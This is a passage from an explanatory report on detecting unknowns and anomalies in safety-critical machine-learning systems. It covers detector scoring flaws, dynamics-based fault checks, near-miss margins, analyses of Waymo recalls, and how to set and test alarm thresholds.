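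The paper also criticises two common ways of scoring detectors. The first is point adjustment, which counts a whole fault as detected if the detector flags any reading within it. Suppose a recording has 1,000 readings, with a fault lasting 100 of them, and a detector flags one reading during the fault and nine elsewhere. This is no better than picking ten readings at random. The detector's precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 10%, and its recall, the share of faulty readings it flags, is 1%. The usual summary, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.02. Point adjustment counts all 100 faulty readings as correctly flagged, which raises F1 to 0.96.

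Point adjustment also hides delays in detection, because a flag on the last reading of a fault scores the same as a flag on the first. The paper gives an example from one of the aircraft benchmarks, where a well-known detector scored highly only because point adjustment counted its late alarms as full detections, though alarms that late might be useless in a real aircraft.

The second flaw is choosing the alarm threshold using the labels of the test data. A deployed monitor has no labels for faults that haven't happened yet. To show how much the two flaws matter, Banerjee and Gupta wrote a simple program that learns nothing and only compares the mean, spread and skewness of each stretch of data with those of a normal stretch. When evaluated with both flaws, it matched or beat leading methods. A team considering a published detector should therefore check whether its scores depend on either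 flaw.

### How the dynamics check works

Banerjee and Gupta's own detector, SPIE-AD, looks for changes in the equations instead of in the readings. It works in five steps.

1. Divide normal recordings into short windows and fit equations to each. With three signals and terms up to squares, there are ten possible terms, and the method keeps only the few that matter.
2. Refine the coefficients with a small neural network until a simulation based on them reproduces the recorded signals. Each coefficient may move only a limited distance from its first estimate.
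3. Store the coefficients from these windows as the set of normal models.
4. Compare each set of coefficients from further normal windows with the stored ones. The score multiplies matching coefficients, adds the products and averages the result over the stored models. The method then finds a range that contains a chosen share of normal scores, such as 95%.
5. In use, fit equations to each new window and raise an alarm if the score falls outside the range.

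For the car, the equation could be deceleration = ω × brake setting, where a setting of 1 is full braking. Good brakes give ω = 8 and a score of 8 × 8 = 64. The worn brakes give ω = 2 and a score of 8 × 2 = 16, far outside any sensible range. The monitor can detect this without an example of worn brakes or a list of possible brake faults.

The table gives F1, in percent, for six of the eight benchmarks, without point adjustment.

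| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| UAVEMA, simulated drone | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| UAVSimG, simulated drone | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| F8Stuck, simulated aircraft | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| AIDCartridge, simulated insulin delivery | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Medtronic, real blocked tube | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epilepsy, real brain recordings | 69.0 | 33.1 |

SPIE-AD did best on all eight and on six older real-world datasets, though the real recordings were much harder. An F1 of 70 could mean that the detector misses three in ten faulty readings and that three in ten of its flags are false. The refinement in step 2 made little difference on simulated data but a large one on real data, which suggests that noise is the main obstacle. All the vehicle benchmarks are simulated, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a real car.

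The range in step 4 limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many faults the monitor will catch. The limit on false alarms may also be too loose for continuous use. If 5% of normal windows fall outside the range and each window lasts ten seconds, the monitor raises 18 false alarms an hour. To reduce that to one in 100 hours, the range would have to include all but one in 36,000 normal windows, and the team would need at least 100 hours of normal recordings to set it. These recordings should include full loads, new tyres and other harmless changes that affect how the car responds.

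The score can also miss faults because it reduces all the coefficients to one number. If the normal coefficients are (3, 4), the normal score is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. A fault that changes them to (7, 1) gives 3 × 7 + 4 × 1 = 25, so the monitor raises no alarm. The score can miss a new term in the equations too, since the term's coefficient is multiplied by its normal value, which is zero. Checking each coefficient separately would catch these changes but cause more false alarms.

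Checks of this kind have other limits. The system's behaviour must follow equations simple enough to recover from a short window of data, and engineers have to tune SPIE-AD for each application. The system must also do something that reveals the fault. A car that cruises for an hour without braking provides no evidence about its brakes, so a cautious design might add a gentle test brake at the start of each trip. The method also can't detect a bad decision, such as steering into a closed lane, when the car responds correctly to its controls.

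### Watching the margins around known hazards

Bad decisions are easier to detect from their results. Dietterich recommends that designers define the states they consider hazardous, put a safety margin around each, and include sensors that detect when the system enters a margin, which counts as a near miss. His examples for a car are coming too near another object and extreme steering or braking. He proposes using the numbers of near misses and anomalies as main indicators of safety, drawing on research into organisations that run dangerous equipment with few accidents.

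Designers set a margin around a harm they know about, but a breach of that margin can reveal a cause they never thought of. The worn brakes, for example, would bring the car too close to the vehicle ahead, and the monitor would record this whatever the cause. Near misses also accumulate much faster than accidents. Suppose a fleet has ten near misses of a certain type a week and one collision every ten weeks, and a new fault doubles both rates. Without the fault, a week with 20 or more near misses would occur only about once in 290 weeks, so the fault would stand out quickly. Collisions alone would take about 100 weeks to provide equally strong evidence.

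This reasoning holds only if near misses and collisions have the same causes, and sometimes they don't. Close passes in a crowded car park may be frequent and harmless, while a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit one without any earlier near misses. A margin in seconds is usually more informative than one in metres, because a gap of 20 metres leaves ten seconds if the car is closing at 2 metres a second but only one second if it is closing at 20 metres a second.

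The monitor also has to measure the gap independently of the software it is checking. If it uses the camera model's list of objects, it will not record a near miss with a pedestrian the camera model overlooked. Lidar can detect solid objects that the camera model missed, and a motion sensor can detect harsh braking without the camera. Neither sensor will reveal a hazard that has no margin to measure. For example, a car driving down an empty closed lane may stay far from every object until it reaches the workers.

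### Counterfactual near misses

A car can also keep its required safety margin only because someone else acted in time. Suppose the car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian standing 0.8 metres from its path jumps back 1.5 metres. The log shows a gap of 2.3 metres, but without the jump it would have been 0.8 metres.

The causal models that Dietterich suggests for finding such events rest on Judea Pearl's theory of causality. In that theory, answering a "what if" question about a past event takes three steps, which could apply to the pedestrian as follows.

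1. Use the recording to estimate what the pedestrian was doing before reacting, including position, speed and direction.
2. Remove the reaction, so that the pedestrian stands still or keeps walking.
3. Replay the event with the car's actual path and measure the smallest gap.

The second step is the hardest, because nobody can observe what the pedestrian would otherwise have done. People often stop at the kerb because a car is coming. If the replay sends all of them into the road, nearly every trip will contain dozens of near misses. A team could count only abrupt movements, but would then miss a person who calmly steps back from a car that should have given way. The car must also have detected the pedestrian, although engineers can sometimes find a missed person later by running a better model on the stored images.

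Dietterich described counterfactual near misses as "unstudied" in April 2025, so there are no figures for how accurately software could find them. He describes a related simulation tool, AdvSim, which takes a recorded drive, changes the paths of nearby vehicles and simulates what the car's lidar would then have measured. By searching for the most troublesome changes, AdvSim increased collisions by 376%. Retraining on the resulting cases reduced collisions, but the car still collided in 17.7% of cases. AdvSim searches for the worst that other drivers might do, whereas a counterfactual check depends on what they would probably have done, so a team would need a realistic model of human behaviour as well as a simulator.

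### Why optimised systems are fragile

Optimising a system against known hazards can use up the margin that would have protected it from unknown ones. Dietterich calls such systems "robust yet fragile" and cites Jean Carlson and John Doyle's theory of highly optimised tolerance.

For example, suppose three hazards would each cause 64 accidents a year if nobody guarded against them, but only two are on the designers' list. The team has 12 units of protection, and each unit halves the remaining accidents from one hazard. A general measure such as a lower speed would spread the units evenly across all three hazards, while an optimised design would put them all on the two listed ones.

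| Design | Accidents from listed hazard A | From listed hazard B | From the unlisted hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even protection, 4 units each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Optimised for the list, 6 units on A and 6 on B | 1 | 1 | 64 | 66 |

In tests of the listed hazards, the optimised design would look four times as safe, with 2 accidents a year against 8. In use, it would have more than five times as many accidents as the other design. It would still be safer overall if the unlisted hazard would cause fewer than 6.4 accidents a year without protection. Whether to keep some general margin therefore depends on how complete the list is, and a team that keeps meeting unlisted hazards has a reason to keep more margin.

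Optimisation can also make a system fragile when its response to one hazard creates another. For instance, a car that strongly avoids slow traffic may move into a lane it should have stayed out of. Testing the response to each hazard separately won't reveal this problem, because each response works on its own and the failure appears only when the two hazards occur together.

### The flooded road

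Recalls of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2026 give examples of such failures on public roads. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reports safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The filings are the company's own accounts and do not show whether any novelty detector raised an alarm, so sorting the incidents by kind requires inference.

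On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather controls and changes to its maps. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it submitted the report on 6 May.

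This incident is best described as a wrong response to a known hazard. The car had detected the water, so it probably didn't fail to recognise something new, and a novelty detector could at best have repeated the warning. Flooding in general doesn't seem to have been an unanticipated hazard either, since the software could already identify flood water. The designers may have missed that slowing down isn't an adequate response on a faster road, so there was perhaps also an unanticipated gap in the rules for that type of road.

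A simple check on behaviour could have caught the error by raising an alarm whenever the car kept moving towards something its software had marked as possibly impassable. The check would not need any information about floods, so it would work equally well for a collapsed road. Traffic Technology Today reported that another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water on 4 April, 16 days before the incident in the filing. If that car had also detected the water, the check would have warned the company earlier.

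### The closed freeways

A second recall, of 3,871 vehicles, followed 13 incidents in which Waymos drove into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs they had failed to recognise. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries.

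The two groups of incidents are probably of different kinds. A ramp closure sign is a familiar object with a known meaning, so the Phoenix incidents look like errors on a known class. They could instead be cases of contextual novelty or covariate shift if the signs were positioned or arranged unusually, but the filing doesn't describe the signs in enough detail to tell. In either case, comparing each route with a list of planned closures would have been a more direct safeguard than a novelty detector. The remedy included a similar change, along with better recognition of construction zones.

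For the Bay Area, the filing gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone and/or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is the type of fragility described above, in which a defence against one hazard leads the car into another. Any competent hazard analysis for freeway driving would include both construction zones and the other hazards, so the unanticipated part, if there was one, was the conflict between them. A hazard study of the car's control decisions might have found that conflict. The filing doesn't give the number of cars, out of the seven, that each cause affected.

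Waymo's remedy changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Slowing down is sensible under uncertainty because it leaves more time to correct a mistake, whatever caused it. An earlier filing about school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), may involve a similar conflict, since it mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles.

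### The two recalls of November 2026

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Reports differ on how many vehicles are affected. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 and concludes that each recall apparently covers the whole driverless fleet. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, gives a consistent figure of "over 4,400" for the closed-lane recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. The earlier freeway recall had the same figure, so someone may have copied it by mistake, and 4,488 is better supported.

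The closed-lane recall followed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but on 9 November three cars entered coned-off lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and was still working on a remedy. By this time closed lanes were a known hazard with their own recall, so these incidents can't count as unanticipated. They suggest that the earlier remedy didn't cover all the conditions that trigger the error.

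Another incident behind the California ban involved a less familiar situation. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that highway patrol officers sometimes slow all the traffic behind them by weaving across every lane with their lights on. A Waymo tried to pass a patrol car doing this and moved briefly onto the shoulder before the officers blocked it. This is probably contextual novelty that shows only over several moments, since a police car, its lights and a freeway are all familiar, but the weaving gives them a special meaning. The incident also resembles a counterfactual near miss. The road stayed safe partly because the officers reacted, which a log of distances alone might not show.

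The recall for manually directed junctions comes closest to a hazard in which every input looks normal. Claims Journal describes a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. These accounts suggest that the software stopped applying the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. An image of a junction with no visible officer is ordinary, and the danger arose because the car no longer took into account what it had recorded a few seconds earlier.

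A novelty detector that scores single images would probably not have raised an alarm in that case. A better safeguard is a rule that keeps an instruction in force until the officer cancels it or the car has good evidence that the officer has left. Waymo finished an update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

The table estimates which checks could have given a useful warning in each case. It assumes that the sensors worked normally.

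| Case | Novelty detector on single images | Check of the car's dynamics | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Little use, since the car had detected the water | Only after the water affected the car's handling | Yes, with a margin around possibly impassable road |
| Ramp closure signs | Doubtful, since such signs are familiar | No | Only if the car had a list of closures |
| Lanes closed by cones | Doubtful, since cones are familiar | No | Yes, if the car detected the line of cones |
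| Weaving patrol car | Doubtful, since the meaning lies in the movement | No | Yes, with a margin around police cars that have their lights on |
| Hidden officer | Unlikely | No | Perhaps, but only just before the collision |

Waymo's cars may still be much safer than human drivers overall. Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes, which would fit a system that handles common hazards very well but fails on less common ones.

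The freeway incidents were also clustered. Of the 24 in the two freeway recalls, at least 15 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, so engineers shouldn't treat such incidents as independent when they estimate how often the next one will occur. The first car to enter a closed lane could also provide a warning for the rest, if a monitor detects the error before the next car arrives.

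## Setting thresholds and testing the detectors

The best threshold for a detector depends heavily on how rare the unknowns are. Suppose a camera records a million frames, about 28 hours at ten frames a second, and 100 of them contain an unknown. A detector with an FPR95 of 30% accepts 95% of the normal frames and 30% of the unknowns. It catches 70 of the 100 unknowns and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 715 is real.

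### Rarity and false alarms

The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. If a share π of inputs are unknowns, and the detector flags a share d of the unknowns and a share f of the normal inputs, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

As π falls, a larger share of alarms are false, even though the detector hasn't changed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives an example from monitoring AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. In the test data, 87% of runs had failed, and precision was about 0.97 or higher. At a setting that catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of successful runs, precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and only 0.06 if 1% did. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) concludes that d and f carry over from a test to a new context, but precision doesn't.

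Even d and f carry over only if the inputs are similar in both settings. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, built detectors from normal surveillance footage in four public collections and tested each detector on all four. The average AUROC was 0.70 on footage from the collection a detector was built from and 0.50, no better than guessing, on the others. Even on the detector's own collection, a threshold that caught 90% of unusual frames produced a median of about 26,000 false alarms an hour.

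The table shows the effect of stricter thresholds in the camera example, assuming that normal scores follow a bell curve and scores for unknowns follow the same curve shifted up by 2.17 standard deviations. This shift gives an FPR95 of 30%.

| Normal frames flagged | False alarms in a million frames | Unknowns caught, of 100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 70 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 44 | 0.4% |
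| 0.1% | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 6 | 6% |

Most of this detector's alarms are false at every setting in the table, even though its AUROC of 0.94 would look good in most papers.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold from the number of alarms that staff can handle. If an operator can check ten false alarms a day from this camera, the detector may flag at most one normal frame in 86,400. The team can set that threshold from normal data alone, without examples of unknowns. But showing with 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit would take about 260,000 independent normal frames with no false alarms.

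### What misses and false alarms cost

The severity recorded in the domain analysis determines how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more unknown. Suppose that missing an unknown does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. At the 5% setting, 30 misses and 50,000 false alarms add up to 80,000 units of harm. The total is 66,000 at the 1% setting and 83,000 at the 0.1% setting, so 1% is the best choice in the table. If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm, the 5% setting is best. If it does only 100 times as much, the 0.1% setting is best, but its total of 9,200 units is only slightly lower than the 10,000 units with no detector at all.

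Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this comparison. Safety gain is the harm a monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the useful work the system loses. Harm values come from the safety analysis, so overlooking a pedestrian on the road can count for more than overlooking one on the pavement. Safety gain can be negative because some false alarms are dangerous. For example, a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause a crash.

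The time available to react limits how long a detector can wait for more evidence. If a car must start braking within half a second of an object coming into view, a detector running at ten frames a second has five frames to decide.

Checking several frames before raising an alarm can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the 100 unknown frames show 20 objects, each visible for five frames, and the team requires at least three flagged frames out of five before an alarm. If errors in different frames are independent, this rule catches 84% of the objects, or about 17 of the 20. It falsely flags 0.12% of groups of five normal frames, so the million frames produce about 230 false alarms instead of 50,000.

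The errors are rarely independent, because a detector that misjudges a plastic bag in one frame will probably misjudge it in the next. If all five frames always gave the same result, the rule would catch 14 objects and raise 10,000 false alarms. A real system will fall between these extremes, and a team can find out where by testing the rule on continuous recordings.

Those tests should also measure the delay before each alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in systems that learn by trial and error. It finds that a detector can separate normal from anomalous scores well, but its scores can still be slow to cross the alarm threshold. AUROC measures only that separation, so it isn't enough to choose the best detector when time is short.

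### Any alarm, or all must agree

Three independent detectors that each flag 1% of normal inputs together flag 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, if any one of them can raise the alarm. Requiring all three to agree cuts false alarms to one in a million normal inputs, but whether this is sensible depends on what the detectors are for. In the table, each detector catches 90% of the unknowns it was built for. In the last column, each also flags 1% of the other kinds of unknowns.

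| Rule | Normal inputs flagged | Unknowns caught, if all three detectors target the same kind | Unknowns caught, if each targets a different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 3% | 99.9% | 90% |
| At least two alarms | 0.03% | 97% | 1.8% |
| All three alarms | 0.0001% | 73% | 0.009% |

Requiring detectors to agree before raising an alarm works when they use different sensors to detect the same thing. It would be a serious mistake with a fog monitor, a novel-object detector and a brake monitor, because an unknown of one kind should normally trigger only one of them. Any one of these three should be able to raise the alarm, and they should share a total allowance of false alarms. Splitting an allowance of 1% equally gives each detector about 0.33%, but a detector for a more harmful kind of unknown can have a larger share.

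An extra detector also has to catch enough unknowns that the others miss to justify its false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. The ensemble wrongly flags 9.4 times as many genuine images, and the published figures imply that it catches only about 6% more generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

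A team can also combine the scores instead of the alarms, as the BROAD ensemble does. Sasli, Xu and colleagues did this for the spectra of short-lived objects in the sky, such as supernovae, in *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026). Four separate groups of scores, each set to a 1% false-alarm rate, caught 4 of 67 novae, a class left out of the classifier's training. The full system, which uses a trained combination of 16 scores, caught 54. Part of this gain may come from allowing more false alarms, since one version of the system raises an alarm if any of three detectors does, each with its own 1% false-alarm rate.

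### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A team must also decide whether a detector should be judged on flagging inputs unlike the training data (a novelty-based standard) or inputs that the model gets wrong (an error-based standard). In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for the error-based standard because the purpose of a monitor is to stop wrong answers from causing harm.

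A detector can be judged by whether it rejects unfamiliar inputs or by whether it rejects the model's errors. The two standards give the same result for novel objects, which a model can't label correctly, but they differ when the model gets a familiar input wrong or an unfamiliar one right. Guérin and colleagues measured the difference by simulating a perfect novelty detector on 27 sets of unknowns, with two networks for each. In most tests with novel classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors because it accepted every mistake on a familiar image. It did worse on covariate shift and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

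The runway monitors of Dario and colleagues show how much novelty detection and error detection can disagree. When the team added a little random noise to the test images, the runway model was still right on 68% of them. One monitor, which compares brightness and similar properties with those of the training images, rejected almost all the noisy images, whether the model was right or wrong. It detected novelty almost perfectly, but it was no better at separating correct answers from errors than rejecting every image would be. A second monitor, which checks the model's internal values, rejected few correct answers but caught only 12% of the errors.

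Errors are also easier to define than novelty. In one of Guérin's examples, brightening a set of small photographs in three steps lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. We can use the labels to count the mistakes at each step, but there is no clear point at which the images stopped being familiar.

The error-based standard is therefore the better test of whether a detector makes a system safer. But its results depend on which errors the test data contains, so it can't show how a detector will handle a kind of unknown the team left out. The novelty-based standard is still useful for choosing images to add to the training set, including those the model got right. Guérin and colleagues also suggest leaving out misclassified training images when fitting a monitor. In their tests, this raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77% without noticeably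 lowering its precision.

### A test plan

The plan below follows from the list of likely unknowns.

1. Build a separate test set for each kind of unknown, with both mild and extreme examples.
2. Check that the "unknown" examples really are unknown to the model.
3. Keep some whole kinds out of all tuning, including the choice of threshold.
4. Fix the threshold, then report the detection rate for every kind, along with the false-alarm rate, the delay and the worst result.

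Separate test sets matter because the usual benchmarks don't specify which type of shift they are meant to test, as *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) points out. The sets need mild examples because novelties that resemble the training data are much harder to detect. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), most detectors' AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the novel classes most like the known ones to those least like them. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that detectors with near-perfect results on standard tests did much worse when the unknowns were chosen for their similarity to the training data.

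Known objects among the "unknowns" distort the results in the other direction. If 10% of the unknown images actually show known classes, a detector that flags every real unknown and has a 5% false-alarm rate will seem to miss 9.5% of the unknowns. Besides searching the training images for unlabelled objects, the team should compare the class lists, including synonyms, and inspect the "unknown" images that the detector rates as most normal, since mislabelled images are often among them.

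People can also check the images directly. Guérin and colleagues describe a test set containing only images that two people independently labelled as unknown. They object that this selection may leave out less obvious cases, and that images people find hard aren't necessarily hard for a network. A sensible compromise is to keep the images the labellers disagreed on as a separate test set.

Holding out whole kinds of threat matters for thresholds as well as for detectors. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors against nine threats: three sets of novel classes, three changes in image quality and three types of attack. They treated each threat in turn as the target and tuned the threshold in four ways, using normal images alone or adding examples of the target, the other eight threats, or all nine.

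Tuning with normal images and the target threat gave the best results, but a team can't count on having examples of a threat it hasn't foreseen. Adding the other eight threats was no better than using normal images alone, and was worse on one measure. Dang and colleagues suggest that examples closely related to the expected threat might work better, but they didn't test this.

One recommendation for teams that don't know the threat is to tune on normal images with the g-mean, the square root of (share of errors caught × share of correct answers accepted). The g-mean doesn't account for how rare the errors are. In the camera example, using the same method to separate unknown frames from normal ones would flag about 14% of normal frames, or about 140,000 in a million. When unknowns are rare, it is better to set the threshold by limiting the number of alarms.

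A team can sometimes estimate what share of unknowns a detector catches without labelling any. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) uses one dataset without novel classes and an unlabelled one that contains a known share of them. Suppose 10% of the insects in field samples are novel, and the detector flags 5% of known specimens and 12.5% of field specimens. If d is the share of novel specimens it flags, then 0.125 = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × d, so d is 80%. Estimating d to within 5 percentage points would take about 17,000 field specimens. If only one specimen in 10,000 were novel, it would take about 7 billion. The method also assumes that future novel specimens resemble those in the field samples.

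A report should give the number of cases behind its worst result. Herd and colleagues tested a model that detected 65% of the people in road images overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few cases, the true rate in those conditions could be from about 8% to 45%, though even 45% is well below the overall rate.

### Whether a threshold survives a change of conditions

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition still works in another. Their system uses four neural networks to detect cars in lidar scans and merges the boxes they predict. It then rejects a merged box if the networks' estimates of its position and size differ too much or, in a second version, if their confidence is too low. The aim is to keep the average share of wrong boxes among those accepted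 below a set limit.

They chose thresholds that should meet the limit with 95% confidence in one condition, then used them unchanged in another. They tested changes between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector. Rain and distance are plausible triggering conditions in the sense of ISO 21448.

With a limit of 1% wrong boxes, one threshold clearly failed on all five random splits of the data when moved from nuScenes to KITTI. Some thresholds also failed on some splits when the distance changed, but none clearly failed when the weather changed. With a limit of 10%, thresholds for at least one of the two uncertainty measures failed on at least four of the five splits when moved from near to far, and likewise from clear weather to rain.

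The failure in rain was not visible in AUROC, which rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, while the average share of wrong boxes among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%. The scores separated right from wrong boxes as well as before, but wrong boxes rose from 33% to 42% of all boxes and were distributed differently over the frames. A threshold can fail in this way whenever errors become more frequent, even if the detector ranks boxes just as well.

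Some thresholds met the 1% limit after a move, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct boxes. A system can meet almost any limit on wrong boxes by rejecting nearly everything, so Patel and Jung recommend reporting the share of correct boxes it accepts. They also recommend setting a second limit on missed objects.

These results count every frame as independent evidence, although successive frames of one recording are not independent. Counted frame by frame, 168 of the 240 tests gave a clear pass or failure. When Patel and Jung instead counted each recording as one piece of evidence, only 5 tests gave a clear result, all of them passes at the 10% limit. The failures in the frame-by-frame count are a strong warning, but the data can't establish them at the stated confidence.

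Even with no wrong boxes, showing that a threshold meets a limit α takes at least n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α) independent recordings, where δ is the accepted chance of error. A 1% limit takes 299 recordings to choose the threshold (δ = 5%) and another 368 to test it (δ = 2.5%). Relying on a 1% limit in rain therefore requires at least 667 separate rain recordings. The nuScenes validation data has 150 recordings, only 24 of them in daytime rain, and KITTI has 45. The study covered one type of detector and only cars, and its rain recordings also differed from the others in location and traffic.

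### Whether every driving scenario needs its own limit

A monitor that checks image noise needs a threshold based on how much noise the driving model can tolerate, and that may depend on what the car is doing. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation, on 1,996 real driving clips. They altered each clip in eight ways: four levels of noise, two of fog, and one each of darkening and brightening. They defined the safe noise level as the highest level at which the average error in the planned path stayed within 15% of its value on clean images.

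Across all the clips, the safe level was 50 on a scale tested up to 70. The next table gives the safe level for each scenario, with a 95% interval. The last column gives the share of cases that fell in the two most severe of six bands, counting only cases in which the alteration changed the model's explanation. The path usually changed much more when the explanation changed.

| Scenario | Clips | Safe noise level | 95% interval | High severity |
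|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 13.6% |
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signals | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersections | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA conclude that a single limit of 50 is too strict for four of the six scenarios with enough clips. Their evidence is weak, because every interval reaches 70 and the scenarios may not really differ. For stop signals, only 56% of the resampled datasets gave a safe level of 70.

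The difference in severity is clearer. High-severity changes occurred in about 2.9% of all stop-signal tests and 0.8% of lane-keeping tests, even though stop signals had the looser noise limit. This is probably because a small error in lane keeping moves the path slightly, while an error at a stop signal can change the plan from stopping to going. High severity here means a large change in the planned path, not a collision, so it's only a rough guide to harm.

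A team that raised the noise limit at stop signals because the average error stayed low could therefore allow more of the worst failures. Disturbances with similar average errors can also differ in how often they cause severe failures. Among the cases with a changed explanation, the strongest noise and the brightening changed the path by similar amounts on average, but 7.5% of the noise cases were high-severity, compared with 4.9% of the brightening cases. Limits for each scenario should account for both the average error and the share of severe failures, and they're safe only if the car can reliably recognise which scenario it is in.

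## Responding to alarms and revising the list of unknowns

When an alarm goes off, the system must act at once, often before anyone knows the cause, and the team must later decide what to repair. When unknowns are rare, most alarms are false, so the immediate action should be something the system can do often without much disruption, such as slowing down. The repair can wait until someone has studied the recording and identified the kind of unknown it contains.

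### Responses for each kind

| Kind | Immediate response | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Slow down or hand over if accuracy has fallen | Label data from the new conditions and retrain |
| Label shift | Hold back decisions that depend on the old proportions | Recalibrate the probabilities |
| Concept shift | Stop relying on the affected outputs | Relabel and retrain, or correct the input if the units have changed |
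| Novel object | Keep clear of it and save the recording | Collect examples and retrain |
| Contextual novelty | Leave extra room | Add the combination to the training and test data |
| Changed dynamics | Reduce speed or stop safely | Mend the part or update the controller |
| Unanticipated hazard | Restrict operation | Redesign |

Recalibration is the easiest of these repairs. If a team knows the new class proportions, it multiplies the model's odds for a class by the ratio of that class's new odds to its old odds. In the X-ray clinic, the odds of illness were 1:1 in training and are now 1:19, so the odds that a patient with the shadow is ill fall from 8:1 (89%) to 8:19 (30%).

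Correcting covariate shift usually requires new data, but a team can sometimes reweight the old data instead. Suppose night scenes make up 10% of the training images but half of the images in use. Giving each night image a weight of 5 and each day image a weight of 0.56 makes the training mix match the mix in use. Reweighting doesn't help if the training set has no night images, and if it has only a few, the model may learn their quirks. After retraining, the shift monitor also needs a new reference group. Otherwise it will keep comparing night images with the old mix and repeat an alarm the team has already dealt with.

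A large fleet can collect examples of novel objects quickly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. If such a fleet met a Onewheel rider once every 10,000 miles, it would record about 200 encounters a week. Until the new model is ready, the cars would also have to avoid these riders without being able to classify them.

Dietterich divides repairs into easy and harder cases. A novel category is easy to address because the team can collect training data for it and retrain. A near miss that the controller caused is also easy, because the team can generate additional training trajectories. Both repairs add training data without changing the design.

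One of his harder cases is a perception failure caused by a new type of obstruction, such as steam from a street grate that hides pedestrians. The team could improve the model's uncertainty estimates so that the controller becomes more cautious when steam is in view, or add a sensor that steam doesn't affect. The other harder case is a new hazard. The team first has to find out under what conditions it occurs. If cars skid on bridges that freeze before the rest of the road, the controller may need road surface temperature as a new input, along with a sensor to measure it. Only then can the team define the hazardous region and retrain the controller to avoid it.

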